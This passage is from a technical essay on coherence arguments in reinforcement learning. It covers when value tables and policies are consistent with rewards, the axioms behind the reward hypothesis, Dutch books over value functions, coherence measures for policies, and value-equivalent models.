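The best expected next value plus this reward equals V(s,t), so the Bellman equation holds at every state and time. The reward is the same for every action, so it does not change which action is best. An agent that follows the table is therefore optimal.

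In the corridor with the false entry of 12, this construction gives three non-zero rewards: 6 for being on the left with one step left, −4.4 for being on the left with two steps left, and −1.6 for being in the middle with two steps left. When only final-state utility counted, an agent that followed the table from the left square lost 2.88. With the three rewards added, the same behaviour is optimal, and the agent's expected total equals the 9.2 in its table.

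Each reward equals the amount by which a table entry violates the zero-reward Bellman equation. Whether an observer treats these amounts as errors or as part of the goal depends on whether they allow per-step rewards, and we can't tell from the table alone which treatment is right.

It is even easier to find a reward that a given policy maximises. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) assigns a reward of +1 to the action that the policy takes in the current state and −1 to any other action. The agent in the food cycle then earns 1 for each exchange. If the policy depends on the history, the reward must also depend on the history.

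### Rewards for states alone

These constructions reward particular actions, or reward the same state differently at different times. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot justify every policy. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward from optimal behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

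Label the actions so that the policy takes a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ the matrix under another action a, and R the list of state rewards. With a discount factor γ, the policy's values satisfy V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation. The current state's reward is the same whatever the agent does, so a₁ is best exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* attributes to Ng and Russell:

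(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0  for every other action a.

This is one linear inequality for each state and alternative action. A constant reward always satisfies them all, and often many other rewards do too. The policy alone does not determine which of these rewards the agent pursues. Because the inequalities are linear, standard optimisation methods can efficiently find the reward that best meets some further criterion, as The Gradient explains.

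Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move. If it always moves, the inequalities require V(B) ≥ V(A) and V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two values are equal, and so are the two rewards. The rewards must also be equal if the agent never moves. But if it goes to A and stays there, its policy is optimal for any reward with R(A) ≥ R(B).

The same reasoning works in general. Any list of values V is the policy's value function for some state reward, namely R = V − γP₁V. The policy is optimal for that reward if P₁V ≥ PₐV for every action a, which is also the condition for it to be optimal in a process that ends after one step with V as the utility of the final state. So if every state can be reached in one step from some state, a policy maximises some non-constant state reward exactly when it is coherent in that one-step process.

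Every policy therefore passes if rewards attach to actions, but if they attach to states, the food cycle fails even though the agent earns something at every step. In some environments, state rewards still exclude very few policies. With ten states and free movement between them, they rule out the same 0.04 per cent as the lenient test did.

### Does coherence imply goal-directed behaviour?

Wentworth does not dispute that any behaviour is optimal for some reward, but replies that this relies entirely on the per-step term, which represents immediate payoffs rather than long-range plans. Even a rock maximises some short-term utility, but few tables of values fit a goal entirely in the distant future.

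One reader thought this left out everything between a single-minded planner and a rock. His example was Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity. Bob's goal combines a final-state utility with a per-step penalty for dishonesty. His value function can violate the zero-reward equation where honesty costs him money, even though he plans ahead and never contradicts himself. Failing the test therefore shows only that an agent does not care solely about final states.

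The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the general objection earlier, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He starts from the familiar claim that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make an agent goal-directed.

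*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the objection with a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function could assign 1 to whatever it does in each possible history and 0 to everything else. A more ordinary case is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back, so the airline has not run a money pump.

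Grace accepts that coherence does not logically rule out any behaviour, but gives two reasons it can still change what behaviour we should expect. First, an argument can make some behaviour less likely without making it impossible. Second, agents may have preferences and beliefs that conflict internally, even if an outsider could invent a goal that fits their actions. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the original membership offered.

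An observer could say that the program wanted this exact sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change its policy. Its designers may also correct it, or more consistent programs may outcompete it. Grace expects such corrections to produce a similar but less conflicted agent. For example, an agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than come to want one peculiar sequence of trades. It would then waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively.

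This makes coherence somewhat predictive, but only for agents that already have something like preferences over outcomes. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal conflict to resolve. Grace also doesn't claim that the pressure is strong. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, humans still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries.

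Another reply to Shah is that a training process that scores an agent by later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles, whatever exotic goal would justify them. A defender of Shah answered that this is a good argument, but that one must first explain why the agent cares about outcomes, and only then ask what a competent agent of that kind would do. Training on outcomes may explain why the agent cares about them, but a coherence theorem does not.

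Shah later agreed that expected utility maximisation has content when an observer knows what a system would do in situations that never arise. He still held that coherence does not imply danger from AI without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are possible. Wentworth's results are compatible with this position because they rest on such an assumption.

### From preferences over histories to rewards

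The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not specify what an outcome is, as Holtman pointed out in his objection to Turner. If outcomes are whole histories, the theorem gives a utility u(h) for each history h. One can always turn u into rewards by setting the reward for each step to the change in utility over that step. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it.

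Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of such a numerical signal. Two papers derive the additional conditions on preferences that the hypothesis requires. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one condition at a time, each stronger than the last.

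Their conditions are easiest to compare in an example. Suppose a traveller reaches a town by bus or by train and then eats soup or salad. The town counts as the same state however the traveller arrived.

| Condition added to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | Utility of a history | What it means for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number for each whole history | Soup can be better after the bus and salad after the train |
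| Memorylessness | r(first step) + m(first step) × utility of the rest, with m > 0 | The same meal is better after both, but possibly by different amounts |
| Additivity | Sum of r over all steps | The same meal is better after both, by the same amount |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | Only the meal matters |

*Memorylessness* means that the past does not affect which of two futures is better. It allows each step to have not only an ordinary reward but also a multiplier m on the value of everything that follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the result an affine-reward MDP. For example, suppose the train is worth 1, the bus 0, soup 3 and salad 2, but the traveller enjoys food only a fifth as much after the train. The train followed by soup is then worth 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6, while the bus followed by salad is worth 2. The traveller therefore prefers the bus and salad,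 despite preferring the train to the bus and soup to salad.

*Additivity* excludes this by requiring the strength of a preference to be independent of the past as well. Every multiplier is then 1, and the train followed by soup is worth 4. *Path-obliviousness* requires the agent to treat two lotteries as interchangeable if they give each final state the same probability. It suits chess, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole performance.

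With path-obliviousness, each step from s to s' earns φ(s') − φ(s). If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, all the intermediate terms cancel:

[φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + [φ(s_T) − φ(s_{T−1})] = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change its starting state, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising the final-state utility φ(s_T). These rewards have the same form as the shaping bonuses for the bicycle, but here the final states can have different potentials, and these differences alone determine the agent's goal.

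Wentworth's restriction is therefore the strongest of these conditions, and the claim that any behaviour is rational relies on the weakest. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply neither of these two conditions. A gymnast who cares about every movement satisfies all four axioms and need not be exploitable.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a single additional axiom that also covers discounting. Suppose an agent compares two futures, A and B, and then compares them again when a step t comes before both. The axiom says that the second preference is γ(t) times as strong as the first, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. To state this without assuming a utility function, they require the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries:

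- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

For instance, let γ(t) be 0.5, and suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 4. If t gives reward r, then t followed by A is worth r + 5 and t followed by B is worth r + 2. The first lottery is worth ⅔(r + 5) + ⅓ × 4 and the second is worth ⅔(r + 2) + ⅓ × 10. Both equal ⅔r + 14/3.

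Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the original four exactly when the utility of a history is r(t) for the first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. Their axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) is 1 for every step, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number. Because γ(t) may vary from step to step, the usual constant discount factor is a further assumption.

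These theorems also explain why rewarding whatever the policy does is a less powerful trick than it seems. A policy specifies only which action is best, whereas preferences over lotteries of histories also specify how much better it is, and they determine the rewards up to a positive scale factor. Under additivity, the preferences for histories that begin in one state are enough to determine the rewards for everything the agent can reach from that state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove this by subtracting the value of the history leading to a later state from the value of that history with its continuation.

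### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward. But a Markov reward may not capture the goal when a designer wants to accept several policies and reject others, or when the best policy requires memory.

Bowling and colleagues discuss two examples that David Abel and others published in 2021. In one, the designer wants the agent to take different actions in two states but doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, it also makes both actions optimal in each state. The two policies that take the same action in both states are then optimal too, although the designer rejects them. These preferences violate the new axiom, because the best action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first.

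In the other example, the designer wants one action in the left state and the other action in the right state. An agent that takes the desired action in the left state never reaches the right state, so no reward can give it a higher return from the left state for a policy that would also act correctly in the right state. Bowling and colleagues reject preferences that distinguish between policies with identical histories, as the designer's do here. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem distinguishes between such policies, since it requires a policy to be optimal even from states it never visits.

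Constraints cause another problem. Suppose an agent wants as much income as possible, provided that its expected energy balance is not negative.

| Option | Income | Energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. But an even chance of B or C has an expected income of 1.5 and a balance of 0, while an even chance of A or C has an expected income of only 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the mixture that contains B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can also violate continuity.

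Risk aversion can require memory. In an example from the same paper, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. An agent that subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, so it has to remember the first number. A Markov reward can express this goal only if the state records that number.

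Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) also object to the completeness axiom in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. A numerical reward has to put a walk on the beach on the same scale as a breakfast, and happiness on the same scale as justice. This excludes the agents with preferential gaps described in the previous section. Abel et al. want researchers to recognise which goals rewards exclude, not to abandon rewards.

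*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify a goal. It counts one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Three of the methods are linear temporal logic, which states conditions such as "eventually reach this state"; reward machines, which keep a limited record of the past and change the rewards accordingly; and rewards averaged over an unlimited time. For any two of these, each can express a task that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

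### A discount that changes the agent's mind

Some preferences over time do not even satisfy memorylessness. For example, an agent might divide each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until the reward arrives, instead of using a constant discount factor.

| Choice | Present value of 10 | Present value of 16 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 after 1 step, or 16 after 3 | 10/2 = 5 | 16/4 = 4 | 10 |
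| 10 after 6 steps, or 16 after 8 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 | 16 |

Both rows can describe the same two rewards, seen five steps apart. At the start, the agent plans to wait for the 16. After four steps, the values are 10/3 and 16/5, so the agent now prefers the 10, although it has learned nothing new. With a constant discount factor γ, it would wait whenever γ² is greater than 10/16, or γ is above about 0.79, and this comparison would be the same at every step.

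The reversal violates memorylessness, since adding five uneventful steps before both options changes which one the agent prefers. No combination of rewards and multipliers can therefore represent these preferences. A trader could also exploit the agent by charging a small fee to swap the 10 for the 16 at the start, and another to swap back five steps later. An agent that foresaw the second swap would refuse to pay for the first, just as foresight protected the academic from her dean.

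The agent changes its plan because it measures delays afresh from each step, not because of the shape of the discount curve. If it always measured delays from the original start, the reward of 10 would keep its weight of 1/7 and the reward of 16 its weight of 1/9, and the agent would carry out its plan. Its rewards would then depend on the date, which the state could record.

The agent's later action is inconsistent with its plan, but an observer who sees only the final choice cannot detect this, because a consistent agent with γ below 0.79 would also take the 10. The example illustrates Grace's point that behaviour can look coherent when the agent's preferences are not.

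### Coherence as a matter of degree

If every policy maximises some reward, one can still ask how many rewards it maximises. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* makes coherence a matter of degree in this way. Xu, Ngo and Soto compare two methods of generating a policy. One method picks a policy uniformly at random. The other draws a random reward between −1 and 1 for every transition and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The coherence of a policy π is

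C(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random choice).

A score above 1 means the policy is more likely to come from optimising a reward than from a random choice. The average score over all policies is 1.

The process with two states, A and B, is small enough to work out by hand. If γ is very close to 1, the best policy repeats whichever loop has the highest average reward: staying in A, staying in B, or moving back and forth. Moving back and forth has the highest average with probability 7/24. A policy chosen at random would do this with probability 1/4, so its score is (7/24)/(1/4) = 7/6. If the random rewards are attached to states instead, the agent goes to the state with the higher reward.

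| Policy | Score with rewards for transitions | Score with rewards for states |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 1.42 | 2 |
| Go to B and stay there | 1.42 | 2 |
| Always move | 1.17 | 0 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 |

The policy that always moves scores above average in one column and 0 in the other. The measure does not imply that all policies are equally coherent, but using it still requires choosing what an agent may care about, and that choice is now made in deciding how to draw rewards.

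Xu, Ngo and Soto also tried to favour simpler goals. Their alternative method picks a number k at random and assigns rewards to only k of the transitions, so on average about half of the transitions have rewards. Making the rewards much sparser can cause a problem, because most policies are not optimal for any reward function that assigns a reward to only one transition, and would score 0.

The scores are hard to calculate directly, even in small processes, because very few random rewards make any given policy optimal. A classifier was therefore trained to guess which method had produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier correctly assigns probability p to the reward method, the score is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

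The experiments used 10,000 randomly generated processes with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a certain outcome, and every state had an action that stayed there. There are about a million possible policies in such a process. For half of the processes the researchers computed an optimal policy for sparse random rewards, and for the other half they chose a policy at random. The classifier never saw the rewards. It received either the policy itself with the transition probabilities, or a few features computed from them:

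- how often the policy stays in the same state;
- how many outgoing transitions are available along its path;
- how many steps it takes to enter a loop, and how long the loop is.

The number of states in which the policy stays put was the best predictor, followed by the available transitions and then the distance to a loop. Policies with higher scores stayed put less often and kept more options open. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The classifiers failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards on every transition, so the experiments do not show that the method can detect simpler goals.

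The preference for movement is partly a product of the set-up. With many random rewards and little discounting, the best loop is usually somewhere other than the current state, so an optimal agent often has to travel to it. An agent whose goal was to leave things as they are would stay put in most states and score low. Xu, Ngo and Soto acknowledge that the uniform distributions are somewhat arbitrary and that a different discount factor or degree of sparsity could change the results. They also note that reaching high-reward states in a toy process may be only weakly related to having a large effect on the world.

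*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) extended the approach to a language model, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, using the error on one random token of each text, on ten tokens, or on all of them, as an analogue of sparse and dense rewards. A classifier trained on the internal activations of models tuned on one dataset could partly recognise the type of training in models tuned on another, and it placed the ten-token models between the other two. But training a model on one token per text does not in itself give it a more distant goal. The classifier detected a trace of the training method, and Xu and Rivera had no independent measure of goal-directedness to compare it with.

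## Can a value function be inconsistent when the transition probabilities are not given?

If an observer may choose the per-step rewards, every value function satisfies the Bellman equation. The result is different if the rewards stay at zero and the observer may choose the transition probabilities. In a 2024 comment, Wentworth suggested testing whether any transition probabilities would make the values satisfy the zero-reward Bellman equation. This is closer to de Finetti's question of whether any probabilities would justify a bettor's prices.

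Wentworth did not determine how much this test would rule out. The bounds, convex-hull condition and numerical cases below are not his, but they rely only on the Bellman equation and the Dutch book theorem.

### What one goal rules out

Suppose the observer knows which states each action can lead to but not how likely they are, and the probabilities may differ at each step. For an action a in state s at time t, let m(a) be the lowest value V(s',t+1) among the states it can lead to, and let M(a) be the highest. Depending on the probabilities, the expected next value can be anything from m(a) to M(a). Some probabilities satisfy the equation for V(s,t) exactly when

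maxₐ m(a) ≤ V(s,t) ≤ maxₐ M(a).

The left side is the value of planning for the worst successor, and the right side is the value of planning for the best. The maximum stays within these bounds whatever the probabilities are. Any V(s,t) between them is possible, because the probabilities can give each action an expected next value of V(s,t), or of M(a) if that is lower. This expected value is never below m(a), and it equals V(s,t) for the action with the highest M(a). Since each equation has its own probabilities, the observer can check every entry separately.

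In the corridor with free moves and final utilities of 6, 0 and 10, suppose the observer knows that a move may fail but not how often. With one step remaining, the middle square can have any value from 0 to 10, because the move to the right might always fail or always succeed. A table that gives it a value of 1 passes, as does the correct table, which gives it 8. The left square must have a value of 6 at that point, because staying there is worth 6 and ending in the middle is worth 0. The false entry of 12 therefore fails whatever the probabilities are.

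An agent that pays 12 for the left square will, one step later, hold a position worth at most 6 by its own table. If an entry is too low instead, a trader can buy the position from the agent, take the action with the best worst case, and sell the resulting position back for more. The trader doesn't need to know the transition probabilities in either case. A table for one goal passes the relaxed test exactly when no trader can guarantee the agent a loss by buying or selling one position and reversing the deal one step later.

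How strict the test is depends on what the observer knows about the successors:

- If each action has one known successor, the two bounds coincide and Wentworth's original test returns.
- If each action has one certain successor but the observer does not know which, V(s,t) must equal some entry for time t + 1. In the ten-turn number game, all 1,000 earlier entries would then have to be among the 100 final utilities.
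- If any action may lead anywhere with any probability, V(s,t) need only lie between the lowest and highest entries for time t + 1. The range of values can narrow towards the start but never widen.

An observer often knows the transition probabilities roughly. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) studies processes in which each transition probability lies in a known interval. Interval value iteration finds the lowest and highest optimal value of each state over all processes that fit the intervals. It also yields a cautious policy that achieves at least the lower bound in all of these processes. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which presents software for such problems, describes the unknown probabilities as chosen by an adversary, who picks the least favourable distribution for a pessimistic value and the most favourable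 for an optimistic one. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2026) likewise solves separately for the worst and best cases, and also allows intervals for the rewards.

These methods bound each value given the goal, whereas a coherence test also compares the agent's values with one another. Suppose moves in the corridor succeed with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The middle square is then worth between 7 and 9 with one step left, and between 9.1 and 9.9 with two. A table with 8 and 9.2 satisfies both bounds but is inconsistent. If the middle is worth 8 with one step left, it must be worth between 9.4 and 9.8 with two, and a value of 9.2 would require a success probability of 0.6.

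### Two tickets on a balloon

The test becomes much stricter when several value functions depend on the same probabilities. Suppose an unmanned balloon follows a fixed schedule for releasing gas. From its present position, the wind will carry it either to the coast (x) or to the hills (y), with unknown probabilities. One final-state utility is 1 if the balloon lands before dark and 0 otherwise. Another is 1 if it lands on dry ground and 0 otherwise. An agent assigns these values:

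| Result | Value now | Value over the coast (x) | Value over the hills (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands before dark | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lands on dry ground | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row is consistent on its own, because the current value lies between the two later ones. But no single probability fits both rows, because the values for landing before dark require a probability of 0.5 that the wind carries the balloon to the coast, and the values for dry ground require 0.375.

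A bookmaker can exploit this with a daylight ticket, which pays 1 if the balloon lands before dark, and a dry-ground ticket, which pays 1 if it lands on dry ground. The bookmaker sells the agent 0.8 of a daylight ticket and 0.6 of a dry-ground ticket, and buys them back one step later at the agent's new prices:

- The agent pays 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76.
- Over the coast, the package is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.70.
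- Over the hills, it is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70.

The agent loses 0.06 wherever the wind carries the balloon, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the wind.

The same argument works for any number of utilities. Write **V**(s,t) for the list of values that the agent assigns to state s at time t, one for each final-state utility. If the policy is fixed and takes action a in s, every utility uses the same probabilities, so

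**V**(s,t) = Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) **V**(s',t+1).

Such probabilities exist exactly when **V**(s,t) lies in the convex hull of the lists for the possible successors. This result is the Dutch book theorem with next-state values as the payoffs. If the condition fails, some package of tickets loses money at every successor. If the condition holds at every state and time, one set of transition probabilities justifies all the value functions.

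In the balloon example, the hull is the segment between (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9). The closest point on it to the agent's current values of (0.5, 0.6) is (0.452, 0.564), which corresponds to a 0.42 chance of the coast. The two points are 0.06 apart, and the stakes of 0.8 and 0.6 give the direction from the closest point to the agent's values.

If a state has two possible successors, one value function determines their probabilities, provided that it gives them different values. Any other value function can then be checked against those probabilities. With three successors, two value functions usually determine the probabilities, but the two can still conflict, because the pair of current values must lie inside a triangle. Testing each value separately would only require the pair to lie inside a rectangle.

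### When each value assumes a different policy

The bookmaker's package works because the balloon follows the same schedule whatever anyone hopes for. The values of an agent that pursues goals usually depend on which goal it will pursue. Suppose that someone can steer the balloon, and that 0.5 and 0.6 are the best attainable chances of landing before dark and of landing on dry ground. The same numbers can then be perfectly consistent:

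| Steering action | Chance of the coast | Chance of landing before dark | Chance of landing on dry ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Descend | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.6 |

An agent that wants to land before dark will climb, while one that wants to land on dry ground will descend. Their values for the current state depend on the transition probabilities of different actions, so the two values need not lie in one convex hull.

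The hull condition does apply to *action values* for the same action, because the probabilities P(s'|s,a) depend only on the state and that action, not on what the agent does afterwards. If 0.5 and 0.6 were both action values for climbing, no probabilities would fit them, even if the agent would later act differently for each goal.

In that case, however, the Dutch book is only notional. Over the coast, the daylight ticket is worth 0.8 if the agent then steers for an early landing, and the dry-ground ticket is worth 0.1 if it steers for dry ground. It cannot do both, so the package need not be worth 0.70. A bookmaker could still profit from an agent that agreed to trade at both sets of prices, but the agent would have good reason to refuse, since the prices apply to futures that cannot both happen. The conflict still proves that at least one action value is wrong, and an agent that relies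 on the wrong one may choose badly even if nobody bets against it.

### One goal at several times

A single goal can also give several constraints if the transition probabilities do not change over time. Suppose moves in the corridor have unknown but fixed success probabilities. An entry of 1 for the middle square with one step left passed the first test. It implies that a move to the right succeeds at most 10 per cent of the time, since success would be worth 10, and a move to the left at most a sixth of the time. With two steps left, the middle square can therefore be worth at most 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A table with 9 there fails, although it would pass if the success probabilities could change from one step to the next.

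The correct table passes, and most of its entries serve as checks. The middle square's value of 8 with one step left can only come from moving right with a success probability of 0.8. That probability gives 9.6 with two steps left and 9.92 with three, which match the table. On the left square, the value of 7.6 with two steps left also implies a success probability of 0.8, and the value of 9.2 confirms it.

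If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, its values at different times can replace its values for different goals. A two-step process with one goal can produce the same numbers as the balloon example. Suppose the final utility is 0.1 in x and 0.9 in y, and the process switches between x and y with probability 7/8 on each step. With one step left, x is then worth 0.8 and y is worth 0.2. A third state, s, leads to x or y with fixed but unknown probabilities. If the agent values s at 0.5 with two steps left and at 0.6 with one step left, the first value again requires a probability of 0.5 for x, and the second requires 0.375.

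This conflict does not produce a sure loss, because the two values of s concern two separate moves out of s, one from each time. If the earlier move leads to x and the later one to y, the package of 0.8 and 0.6 is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.18, and the agent makes a profit. But the *expected* worth of the package is 0.70 for any fixed probability of x, so the agent loses 0.06 on average in every environment of this kind.

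For some questions, it does not matter whether the transition probabilities are fixed or changing. In *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*, de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) studied processes without choices whose transition probabilities lie somewhere in known sets, and calculated the lowest and highest possible expectations. *Computing Lower and Upper Hitting Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) relies on a theorem that the lowest and highest chances of ever reaching a target are the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or may vary over time. So the bounds on a single number can be identical in both cases, even though a table of values may be consistent only if the probabilities vary.

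### How value functions narrow down the model

Consistent values can fit many environments equally well, because they need not determine all the transition probabilities. In the corridor, the agent never benefits from moving left from the middle or away from the right square, so the correct table of values is the same whether those moves always succeed or always fail.

Researchers have studied this lack of uniqueness because it lets an agent plan with a simplified model. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define a model as a set of rewards and transition probabilities. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if applying the Bellman equation of any of those policies to any of those functions gives the same result in both models. Each function assigns a number to every state,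 but it does not have to be a value function.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of models equivalent to the true one. The following example has one action, three possible successor states and no immediate reward. Each row adds a function to those above it.

| Function added | At x | At y | At z | Current value | Probabilities that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
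| A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Any with equal chances of x and z |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | x 0.3, y 0.4, z 0.3 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | x 0.3, y 0.4, z 0.3 |

C provides no new information because it is always 10 minus A. This is an example of another of their results, that adding a linear combination of existing functions never excludes any models. Here the combination includes a constant function, whose expected value is the same under all probabilities.

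They also show how fast the set shrinks. Suppose there are n states, A actions, known rewards, k linearly independent functions, and m policies that are independent in every state. The set of equivalent transition probabilities then has at most n(nA − mk) dimensions, and it reduces to the true probabilities when m = A and k = n. This bound does not use the fact that probabilities sum to 1. With that constraint, n − 1 functions are enough, provided no combination of them is a non-zero constant. In the example, two functions were enough for three successors.

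Value equivalence is closely related to Dutch books, though the paper does not discuss them. It compares each model with the real environment, so it never rules out the true model if the permitted set includes it. An agent's own values, however, may not fit any model. If the agent in the table valued C at 6 instead of 5, no transition probabilities would fit. It would pay 11 for one unit each of A and C, which together are worth 10 at every successor. Adding functions therefore narrows the possible models to one if the agent's values are accurate, but may leave none if they are not.

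Adding more value functions does not always narrow the set of possible models to one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) keeps the reward fixed and requires only that each policy have the same value in the model as in the real environment. Several models usually meet this requirement, even when it covers every policy. Suppose each state records an image whose background never affects the reward. No value function for that reward depends on the background, so a model can let the background change in any way.

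All these models are nevertheless safe to plan with, since an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the real environment. Matching the values of all deterministic policies is enough for this guarantee. Leaving one out can remove it, because that policy might be the only optimal one. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) gives a version of this result for processes that end at a fixed time, in which the values must agree at every step.

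This helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Its training requires the model to predict rewards, values and actions, but not to reproduce future states. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's training error also limits the error in policy values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes the models that match the values of all deterministic policies as the largest class of this kind that guarantees optimal planning. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that must reach a given goal, requiring only that a predicted state have the same value for that goal as the real one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model can be good enough for a limited set of policies and functions even if it simulates the environment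 poorly.

### Changing the model to fit the values

Some agents learn their own model of the transition probabilities, so one can check their values against that model even if the true probabilities are unknown. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* pointed out that people's values develop alongside a flawed and incomplete model of the world. In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) call a model and a value function *self-consistent* if together they satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent's policy.

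Self-consistency is easy to achieve without learning anything. A model that predicts no rewards, combined with values of zero everywhere, satisfies the equation perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore always combined self-consistency with training on real experience. In small random processes, they compared three ways to reduce the disagreement between model and values on imagined steps:

- The "direct" update holds the predicted reward plus the next value fixed, and adjusts the earlier value prediction to match. Because that prediction comes from several steps of the model, the update changes the model as well as the values.
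- The "reverse" update holds the earlier value fixed, and adjusts the predicted reward and what follows to match.
- The "residual" update adjusts both sides at once.

When the task was to learn the values of a given policy, the direct update was faster than Dyna, an established method that adjusts only the values to fit the model. The residual update did not help, and the reverse update made learning worse. Like Wentworth's relaxed test, the reverse update looks for an environment that would justify the current values. An observer can use such a search to check whether the values are consistent, but a learner that updates its model this way risks changing an accurate model to fit inaccurate values.

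### Solving the Bellman equation for the probabilities

If an agent has action values for enough goals, an observer can try to calculate the transition probabilities those values imply. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for this called *P-learning*, which holds the values fixed and adjusts a model until it fits them. Q-learning instead adjusts the values to fit the environment, and inverse reinforcement learning adjusts the rewards. All three methods try to make the rewards, values and transition probabilities consistent.

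For each state and action, the Bellman equations for all the goals form a linear system Mp = q, where p contains the unknown probabilities of the next states and q contains the action value for each goal. M has a row for each goal and a column for each next state. Each entry is the reward for arriving in that next state plus the state's discounted value, both under that row's goal.

The balloon's values show what happens when an agent is inconsistent. Treat 0.5 and 0.6 as action values for the same action, with no immediate rewards or discounting:

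0.8pₓ + 0.2p_y = 0.5  and  0.1pₓ + 0.9p_y = 0.6.

The only solution is pₓ ≈ 0.471 and p_y ≈ 0.614. Their sum is exactly 0.76/0.70 (about 1.086), the price of the bookmaker's package divided by its later worth. This is the same fault as with rain tickets whose prices add up to more than 1. The basic form of P-learning would converge to this solution, because it doesn't force the numbers to be probabilities. Letcher and colleagues also describe a version that keeps them within the permitted range. The best fit with genuine probabilities is a 0.42 chance of the coast, which matches neither action value exactly.

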